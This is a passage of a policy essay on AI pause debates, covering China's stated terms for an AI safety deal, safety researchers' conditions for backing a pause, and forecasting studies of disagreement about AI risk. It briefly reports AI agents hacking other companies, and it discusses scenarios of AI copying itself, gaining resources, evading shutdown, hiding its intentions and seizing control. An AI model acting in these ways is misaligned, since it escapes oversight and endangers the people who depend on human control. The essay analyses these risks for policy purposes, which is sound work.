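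Outsiders could check whether American companies face such rules. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States already meets much of this condition, citing an Illinois law that will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. Four weeks after the post, the two governments agreed on their incident channel, although the audits were still more than a year away. Beijing had either decided that American rules were good enough or never meant to insist on the condition. Because the condition came from a social media account, officials could drop it without contradicting themselves.

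### What outsiders say China wants

The demand that no agreement leave China permanently in second place comes mainly from outsiders. It fits the ministry's insistence on equal rights, but the Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech do not mention it. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the American writer Mark Beall recalls telling someone in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. One unnamed person's remark, retold by an advocate of a deal, is weak evidence of government policy. But it shows why people in Beijing may not find the history of arms control as reassuring as Americans do.

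Outsiders also disagree about how the American lead affects China's interest in an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). China Books Review's *Before parity* argues instead that credible talks on control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina collection, thinks Chinese leaders gave the safety of general AI models low priority while China's own models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models caught up.

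If Bessent is right, Beijing should lose interest as the gap narrows. Xi's speech came as Chinese models were approaching the best American ones, which fits Lu's explanation better. But AI systems were also becoming more dangerous, so the speech does not show which development mattered to him.

| Term | Who states it | Could outsiders tell when it was met? |
|---|---|---|
| The UN is the main channel | Officials, 2025 and 2026 | Yes for a UN treaty, but Beijing also talks to Washington directly |
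| Equal rights to develop AI | Officials, 2023 | Only after deciding whether it means equal rules or equal capability |
| An end to technology barriers | Officials, 2023 and 2025 | Yes, if China listed the export controls it wanted lifted |
| No use of safety as a pretext for containment | Xi in general terms, July 2026; the CCTV-affiliated account, August 2026 | No, because it depends on American motives |
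| The same rules for American companies | The CCTV-affiliated account, August 2026 | Mostly |
| No permanent second place | Outsiders | Only with an agreed measure and date |

### Chinese scholars and former officials

Some Chinese experts have been more specific about the danger than their government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades. In September 2024, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Tsinghua University's Xue Lan joined Chinese and Western scientists in a statement issued after a meeting in Venice. They wanted developers to make a high-confidence case that any model with capabilities above set thresholds was safe before deploying it. This is an if-then commitment, but it is not Chinese policy, and the signers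 left the thresholds for others to set.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua, is more concerned with how to start talks. Xiao (2026) concedes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing has not publicly stated a clear agenda for them, which lets Americans shape it. Xiao recommends starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and naming emergency contacts for AI incidents. Washington could help by not imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. These conditions are modest, and a binding limit would presumably require much more.

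Other commentators doubt that American companies mean what they say. In the Global Times article that interpreted American calls for a slowdown as containment, Qi quotes telecommunications expert Ma Jihua, who predicted in September that no company would slow down. Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, which counts somewhat against that prediction, though the delay was short.

The most detailed Chinese response to a proposed pause is *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. They published it on 17 June, thirteen days after Anthropic's proposal. Their main objection is that nobody could verify a pause, because developers can train models secretly in private data centers, outsiders can hardly detect better algorithms, and there are no agreed standards or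 independent inspectors. They add that eight American technology companies had just agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where foreign inspectors presumably could not go.

Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. Yao and colleagues reply that arms control covers stable technologies, whereas AI might advance by several generations before negotiators finished. They also think a pause would miss many startups, universities and open-source developers. That second objection is weaker against a pause on the largest training runs, because few of these groups can afford them, but it will matter more as training gets cheaper.

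The rest of the analysis is mostly about Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidentially to go public three days before it called for a pause, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. It also reportedly helped the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. Yao and colleagues find it suspicious that Dario Amodei did not sign the 2023 pause letter, though he has since explained why he saw little use in a pause then. Anthropic may well profit from its warnings, but they could still be true.

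Most of Yao and colleagues' objections about verification would disappear if inspectors could find hidden training runs and had access to the United States' classified AI work. Meeting those conditions could test whether Yao and colleagues would change their minds, though they do not say they would then support a pause. They cite American skeptics on whether recursive self-improvement is near, and say little about how dangerous they think it would be.

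The center is also not very independent of the government. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists it among the initiatives launched at that year's official AI conference. Yao, the center's secretary-general, appeared in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), a state television report on Xi's speech. The analysis is therefore good evidence of which arguments are acceptable in Beijing, but weaker evidence of what Chinese researchers think privately.

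### Whether a threat would produce a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", most obviously by restricting China's supply of advanced chips, to encourage a mutual deal. In effect, Washington would offer to give up throttling in exchange for pacing.

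Chinese officials object to this kind of pressure. In April 2026, after American accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property, Guo urged Washington to stop its "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), Liang and Hu complain that Anthropic's *2028* paper advised Washington to slow China's AI development instead of pursuing dialogue.

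These complaints are weak evidence that a threat would fail, because a government would object to pressure whether or not the pressure worked. A better reason for doubt is that Chinese companies are already trying to replace American technology, and if they succeed, the threat will weaken every year. For the threat to work, Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would ease its restrictions after a deal, which is hard when many American politicians want the restrictions with or without one.

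A threat could also make American warnings less convincing. Suppose a Chinese official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thinks Washington would warn of one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because a warning might help hold China back. By Bayes' rule, an American warning would raise the official's estimate to only about 14%. Suppose the official also thinks Washington would block a valuable American model 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Blocking one would by itself raise the estimate from 10% to 40%.

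The restriction would have to look like a response to a shared danger. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. A Chinese official could easily see the order as another export control because it was aimed at foreigners.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest so that existential risks do not become bargaining chips. Salib and Goldstein would link the two. Linking them makes more sense if Beijing understands the danger and is holding out for better terms, and separating them makes more sense if Beijing doubts the danger because it distrusts Washington.

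### Bargaining demands and changes of mind

A government's demands in return for accepting limits are different from what would change its judgment of the danger. China could get everything it asked for and still think the danger small, or it could become convinced of the danger while American chip controls remained in place.

The earlier example of a race worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser also shows why a signed agreement would not reveal which had happened. For China:

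Value of racing = 10 × chance of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe)

In a close race, with a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of catastrophe, the value to China of racing came to 3.2, so China would refuse a deal worth 2. The table shows three changes that would each lead it to sign.

| Change | Value of racing | Value of the deal | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2 | Race |
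| The United States offers better terms | 3.2 | 4 | Sign |
| A threat of throttling cuts the chance of winning to 20% | 1.6 | 2 | Sign |
| Evidence raises the estimated chance of catastrophe to 60% | 1.6 | 2 | Sign |

Only evidence changes China's judgment of how dangerous AI is. A government that signed because of a threat would have a reason to leave once the threat faded. Outsiders could learn more about China's judgment from what Beijing does without offers or threats, such as whether Chinese regulators delay a valuable Chinese model after it fails a safety test.

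China's decision to discuss AI safety with the Biden administration seems to have depended more on the possible downsides than on evidence. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in that administration, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was cold to the idea at first, then gradually realized that talking had no major downside.

Chinese technical bodies have nevertheless become more concerned about losing control of AI. A Chinese standards committee's first AI safety framework already mentioned AI trying to seize control from humans, according to China Media Project (2024). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found more concern about loss of control in the second version. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that its aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival,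 according to China Daily.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction could escape human control. But it also makes promoting innovation the first priority. In an interview reposted in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators may use the framework as a yardstick, though it is not binding. The framework's preface does not specify how much evidence of self-improvement would justify putting safety ahead of innovation.

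The closest thing to an official statement of what would change China's position is a July 2023 remark by Zhang Jun, then its UN ambassador, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zhang called for humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" but did not define a critical moment. The Yuyuantantian post suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which at least connects evidence to a policy. To make this testable, Beijing could name a capability, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission, and promise to halt larger training runs if a joint test found it in any country's model. It would also have to say what it would conclude if the test found nothing.

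### What censorship and translation hide

People in China may have made such statements in private, despite the lack of them in public. Scholars who thought China should stop developing advanced AI would have good reasons not to publish that view. Xiao wants venues where Chinese and American experts can disagree without political or professional consequences, which suggests there are too few now. The leaders' own discussions are even harder to observe. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the DigiChina collection that Xi's most substantive earlier remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them.

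Foreign collections have their own bias. MIRI wants a treaty and looked for promising statements, so its collection does not show how common they are. Global Times may have selected its experts for the opposite reason. All three in its September article agreed that the slowdown debate was about preserving American dominance.

Translation can change the apparent meaning of a statement. On 14 September a reporter asked Guo about calls by Elon Musk and others for a slowdown, and about their claim that China's strength in AI might threaten American security. Sputnik's *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026) reports in Chinese that Guo criticized people who spread "threat narratives" (威脅敘事). Global Times translated this as "fear-mongering" and presented it as a reply to the slowdown debate. An English reader could conclude that Guo had dismissed the danger of AI, but he may have been rejecting only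 the claim that China was a threat. His call for stronger safeguards the next day makes the second reading more likely.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. In the official English version of his speech, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, while an independent translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety". Arcesati adds that "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A promise to keep AI safe and controllable could therefore mean preventing an AI takeover, censoring chatbots or using Chinese chips. To tell whether the two governments feared the same thing, negotiators would first need to agree on the behavior or capability they wanted to prevent.

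An end to named export controls would be the easiest Chinese term to check, but it is a bargaining demand. The thresholds that Fu and Xue endorsed are closer to a description of what would change minds, though they lack numbers and do not commit Beijing to anything. No Chinese official seems to have said what evidence would justify a halt, or what they would conclude if years passed without such evidence.

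## When safety researchers who oppose a pause would support one

Some AI safety researchers have been much more open than Chinese officials about when they would support a pause. They agree with pause advocates that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they expect that pausing now would waste time that would be more useful later, or would require dangerous government powers. Even when they have not stated conditions for supporting a pause, their objections often imply some.

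### The 2023 pause debate

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, hosted a week-long debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the participants disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Most posted an essay and did not engage with the others. The main exception was a long argument in the comments under Nora Belrose's essay.

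Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they have to watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued that a pause would break this cycle by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to study, and she thinks the theories they produced did little good and spread misleading ideas. But Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had asked a few alignment researchers about this, and they said they still had plenty to do with GPT-4.

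Belrose's argument suggests that a pause would make sense once existing models misbehaved in ways that researchers did not know how to fix. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 may meet that condition. But Belrose did not state that condition herself, and someone could repeat her argument at every level of ability, because researchers will always have something new to learn from a stronger model.

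She also warned of a hardware overhang, the extra computing power that would build up during a pause and could let AI advance suddenly afterward. Belrose assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, making it 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. At that rate, it would rise only about 15% during a six-month pause, so the objection is much weaker against short pauses, although companies would also keep installing more chips.

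Belrose fears such a leap because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from AI that improves too fast for people to correct. In 2023 she expected progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. If AI systems began to improve one another very quickly without a pause, her reasoning would support slowing them down.

That might still not win her support, because she also thinks a global pause would be harmful even if it worked. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, she estimated a roughly 30–40% chance of tyranny if governments enforced a global pause, and a 1–2% risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a successful pause would create at least 15 times as much danger as it could remove.

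David Manheim asked Belrose whether she was imagining a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. She answered that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but that a pause would very likely need global government. Much of their disagreement depends on whether inspections would be enough. If states limited AI chips for several years through inspections alone, Belrose should lower her estimate of the risk of tyranny. If inspections kept failing, Manheim should become more doubtful that a treaty can work without stronger powers.

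Matthew Barnett mainly worried about a pause that never ends. He saw a 10–50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months, then decided to close all of them. The United States never banned new nuclear plants, but its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements. Barnett also pointed out that a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a permanent ban on testing above ground in 1963.

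These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961, so the treaty replaced a pause that had already collapsed. Germany first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, nine years before Fukushima. Barnett himself listed pauses that did end, including one in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms and one in 2014 on research that could make viruses more dangerous.

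Barnett's better argument is that a temporary pause could become permanent if ending it required developers to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions, which they might fail to do for decades. A law that expired on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it would answer part of this objection. Barnett was undecided about brief pauses, and he conceded that even a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. But he gave no test for "clearly imminent", and governments that waited until a catastrophe was that close might have no time left to negotiate.

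### Saving a pause for later

During the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for a conditional pause, which would begin only when an AI system reached a stated level of danger. For example, a developer might have to stop when its model could complete 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80% reliability. Development could resume once the developer had shown that the model would not cause the harm in question. A conditional pause would be easier to agree on than an immediate halt because nobody would have to stop anything they are already doing.

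The trigger is specific and observable, but like other if-then commitments, it would need a buffer in case testers underestimated a model. The researcher did not say what people should conclude if models never reached the trigger.

A surgical pause would start just before dangerous AI arrived and use up the West's lead over China, so it requires knowing how large that lead is. If estimates ranged from six months to two years, a cautious government could count on only six months. One company could carry out such a pause alone, and Alexander notes that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something like it, with varying credibility. In 2023 he was willing to consider a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise a weaker one that would not let hostile countries get ahead.

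Carl Shulman, who has long studied the risks of advanced AI, argued in a 2023 interview that people's willingness to pause would do more good later, and that a voluntary pause might use it up too early. He added that he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. Outsiders could easily check whether this condition had been met.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, also treats the time available for a pause as limited. He thinks a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AI can help with the problems people want time to solve, and he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He calls these views very tentative, and he supports efforts to prepare for a pause because the world may need one by then.

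How long to wait depends on how much more useful a later pause would be and on the chance that it would come too late. Suppose a pause in two years would be k times as useful as one now, and there is a probability L that by then it will be too late or politically impossible. Waiting is better if:

k × (1 − L) > 1

With Davidson's k of 10, waiting is better unless L is above 90%. If a later pause would be just twice as useful, waiting is better only if L is below 50%. L should rise as AI becomes more dangerous, and k should fall toward 1 once AI can do most of the research. Someone who says "not yet" should therefore expect to support a pause eventually, and could publish estimates of L and k every few months so that others could see that time approaching. The formula leaves out Davidson's point that a pause now might make a later one more or less likely.

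One safety researcher, replying online to a skeptic of short pauses, proposed a trigger for a pause based on the speed of progress. The researcher worried that AI might go from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year. Developers might then have only a few months for the most important alignment work and spend about 7% of their effort on it. Two more years at 70% would multiply both the time and the share of effort by about ten. The researcher guessed that this could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, from their estimate of 30%.

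Under this proposal, governments or companies would slow AI only enough to make the transition last at least two and a half years. If the transition already seemed likely to take longer than that, they wouldn't need to slow it. Evidence could therefore count against a pause as well as for one, which few other proposals allow. But to apply the rule, people would have to predict before the transition began how fast progress would be, using information that companies may keep secret.

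How well people use a pause may also matter more than how long it lasts. Another commenter would prefer a one-year pause with Buck Shlegeris in charge to a three-year pause run by the average head of an AI laboratory. The commenter expects AI systems to do most of the safety research during a pause, so the results would depend heavily on whether someone competent directed and checked the systems' work. A supporter of late pauses could make their support conditional on who would run the research and how much computing power they would get.

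### Karnofsky's partial bans

Holden Karnofsky gave one of the most detailed accounts of which pauses he would support in *We're Not Ready*, published soon after the 2023 debate. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon and kept roughly the same approach. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause general improvements in AI, production of the most useful chips and research into better algorithms.

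Karnofsky's ideal pause would end when it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before developers went further. He thought the whole sequence might take decades. It would require a scientific understanding of AI good enough to detect early signs of any dangerous ability that people lacked adequate protection against. This standard is clearer than "proven safe" because it allows progress in steps, but he did not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

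He was much less sure about the partial bans that governments might actually adopt, and gave two examples.

| | Ban he would probably welcome | Ban he would consider bad |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A US law with broad public support | Executive orders that the other party would probably overturn |
| Intended duration | Until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks | Probably until the next change of party |
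| Enforcement at home | Fairly weak at first | Spotty |
| Enforcement abroad | No progress yet | Not specified |
| Chips and algorithms | No limits | No limits |

Since neither ban would slow chips or algorithms, his choice depends mostly on how long the ban would last and what it would signal to other countries. He hoped an American law would strongly signal how serious the danger was, and so lead to international enforcement. A short-lived order might leave developers with all the disadvantages of an overhang and little time for safety work. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill of 2026 does poorly by this standard, because it could end as soon as a new agency was running.

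Karnofsky said he had "very low confidence" in his support for the law and could imagine changing his mind easily. He did not say what would change it, but his reasoning suggests it might change if the United States passed such a law and other countries responded by racing harder, because the signal he was counting on would have failed.

One commenter doubted that the public would accept Karnofsky's ideal pause, because stopping chip production could effectively dismantle Nvidia. Another wondered whether his finances had influenced his preference for company safety policies over an immediate pause. He had disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He defended the policies as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the risk could accept, but said regulation would still be necessary and should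 almost certainly be stricter.

### Tools before a pause

By 2026 much of the discussion had moved from whether to pause AI development to whether to prepare for a pause. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published that March, is an imaginary conversation in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. The supporter wants the United States and China to build the infrastructure for a pause and agree on a red line that would trigger it. They would also agree on green lines, the methods of control they would need to see before development resumed. People could keep using existing models during the pause.

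Several readers called the opponent a straw man. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 427* that good objections exist, but that real debates rarely reach them. His complaint is fair as applied to most campaign groups, which ask for a treaty, but he went too far in claiming that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. Karnofsky had said he would probably welcome an American ban without foreign partners, and Eli Lifland has since called for the United States to pause first and then negotiate.

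In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. They did not say when anyone should use the tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government. Dario Amodei also signed, although he rejects a pause.

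The request helps separate people who want a pause later from people who never want one. Someone who expects to need a pause in two years should want inspectors and monitoring equipment to be ready by then. But Belrose, like anyone who fears enforcement of a pause more than AI, has reason to oppose building these tools at all.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, calls this preparation "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He would ask people who dismiss the danger what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint. His own worries are about a pause's practical effects, such as concentrating power or giving ground to authoritarian governments.

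Carlsmith also proposes a rule for when an ideally managed pause should continue. Like Bostrom, he counts the deaths that a safe superintelligence could have prevented as a harm of delay, but he adds the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroys civilization first. He estimates that another year of pause is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The 0.1-point threshold applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival and assumes a 10% chance per century of some other existential catastrophe.

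The rule sets when to resume as well as when to stop. But researchers disagree about the risk by tens of percentage points, so they could hardly agree that it had fallen by half a point in a year.

### Recognizing the right moment

Researchers who say "not yet" to a pause hold a testable position only if they say how to recognize the right time. A common answer is that models must be advanced enough for researchers to learn from them. Davidson thinks a pause soon after GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful, while Karnofsky wrote the year GPT-4 came out that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models. They applied much the same standard to the same generation of AI and disagreed, so the standard is not specific enough to identify the right time.

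A reader of *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argued that critics of early pauses face the same difficulty as advocates. If nobody can tell when to pause, the reader asked, how can anyone tell that it is safe to continue? The reader thought the only further evidence from continuing would be whether people were still alive. That goes too far, since developers can also learn from tests and from accidents that people survive, but the question is still a good one for anyone who treats continuing as the cautious choice.

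Researchers can reply that the right moment for a pause depends on facts no one can list in advance, including the state of alignment, the size of a rival's lead and the public's willingness to act. Their views may also depend on arguments they have not heard yet. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* was written by someone who favored a pause and, after the Hugging Face break-in, thought a pause was fairly likely. A conversation with a contributor to a research group called Anima Labs then made the writer more wary of pausing, a change that no one could have predicted from a list of capability thresholds.

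This is a good reason not to rely on a single trigger, but it is not a reason to have none. A researcher could name several events that would each be enough for them to support a pause, and leave room for others. They could also set a date by which they would either support a pause or explain publicly what was still missing.

Some people may hold back from supporting a pause for political reasons. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, and his co-author Gabe say that too many of the people they have talked to would like AI progress to stop but publicly ask for less, because they think a stop is infeasible and want to be taken seriously. A safety test would not change what such people say in public, but seeing respected colleagues ask for a pause might. Leahy and Gabe support a stop themselves and were describing private conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is.

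The replication test proposed in 2023 is the most specific of these researchers' conditions, and the proposal to stretch the transition over two and a half years is the most symmetric. Karnofsky named a law he would probably support, but too tentatively for anyone to hold him to it. Researchers who say only that a pause should come later give outsiders no way to tell whether that time has already passed.

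## Surveys, forecasting studies and joint work between opponents

Researchers who publish what would change their minds choose which questions to answer, and few say what they would conclude if the event they name never happened. In a few studies, people on both sides of the AI debate answered the same questions, including what they would think if an event did not happen. These studies are mostly about the risk from AI, not treaties, but they can show whether any of the same conditions would change minds on both sides.

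### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts in fields relevant to human extinction, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The institute rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments.

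*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the arguments persuaded hardly any of the AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about the near future, so their short-term forecasts do not explain the gap.

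Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025. The experts came closer, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so this result gives little reason to trust the experts more about extinction.

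Some critics thought the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little. The institute designed its next study partly to answer this criticism.

### A longer argument with fewer people

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 skeptics who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organizers began their search for this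 group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. They picked both groups because they disagreed strongly, so neither group represents AI researchers or the public.

The skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky. For eight weeks the two groups argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

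They tried to predict whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

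Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not explain the gap well either. When the organizers asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had said. The groups differed more in where they put the burden of proof. Skeptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

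### How much a crux was worth

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all had a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk that each answer implied if the event did not happen.

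They scored each question by its value of information, the measure that Dai and colleagues also use for cruxes. Dividing that value by a person's starting uncertainty gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For example, someone might put the risk at 20% and the chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown at 35%. If that person would raise their estimate of the risk to 28% after seeing this and lower it to 15.7% otherwise, the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty on average, which was enough to make this one of the better questions in the study.

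For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, though the answer would not change the median skeptic's estimate at all. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate had risen to at least 5%.

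Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind among their peers mainly as a sign that strong new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but such conditions don't help outsiders much, because outsiders still don't know what would persuade the peers. If everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, nobody may do so.

The table shows some of the other answers. Each figure is a median for the whole group, so a row does not describe any single participant.

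| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
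| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| An AI safety body includes the United States and China | 25% | 17% | 15% | 0.1% |

The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the US government required tests before companies deployed AI, or if AI became a partisan issue, although all three are popular topics.

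### The question that would close the most distance

The best shared crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The researchers compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. For 49 of those pairs, some version of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question.

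In one typical pair, Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The study's best question would therefore bring these two people about one point closer, or about 5% on the study's logarithmic scale.

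Yael and Blake would move closer together only if the evaluators found none of the abilities. If the evaluators did find them, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Most of the agreement that this study could predict would therefore come from several uneventful years, rather than from the frightening demonstration that many people imagine will bring the two sides together. Yael's estimate could also move in either direction, since it would fall if the abilities were absent. Few of the campaign texts contain anything comparable.

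The effect is so small partly because of a limit that Carlsmith derived, under which a skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The 2030 deadline also leaves seventy years in which a catastrophe could still happen. And the researchers did not ask how people would react to several events together, which could change their estimates much more than any single event.

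Other questions would widen the disagreement between the groups. One was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did not, concerned participants would become slightly more worried and most skeptics would not react. Both groups expected this outcome, so by the study's calculation the question would increase a typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

### Disagreement about when

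The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less severe than extinction, such as AI halving the population or making most people's lives miserable.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

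These are also medians, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected robots to improve slowly and people to remain necessary for a long tail of important tasks. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely.

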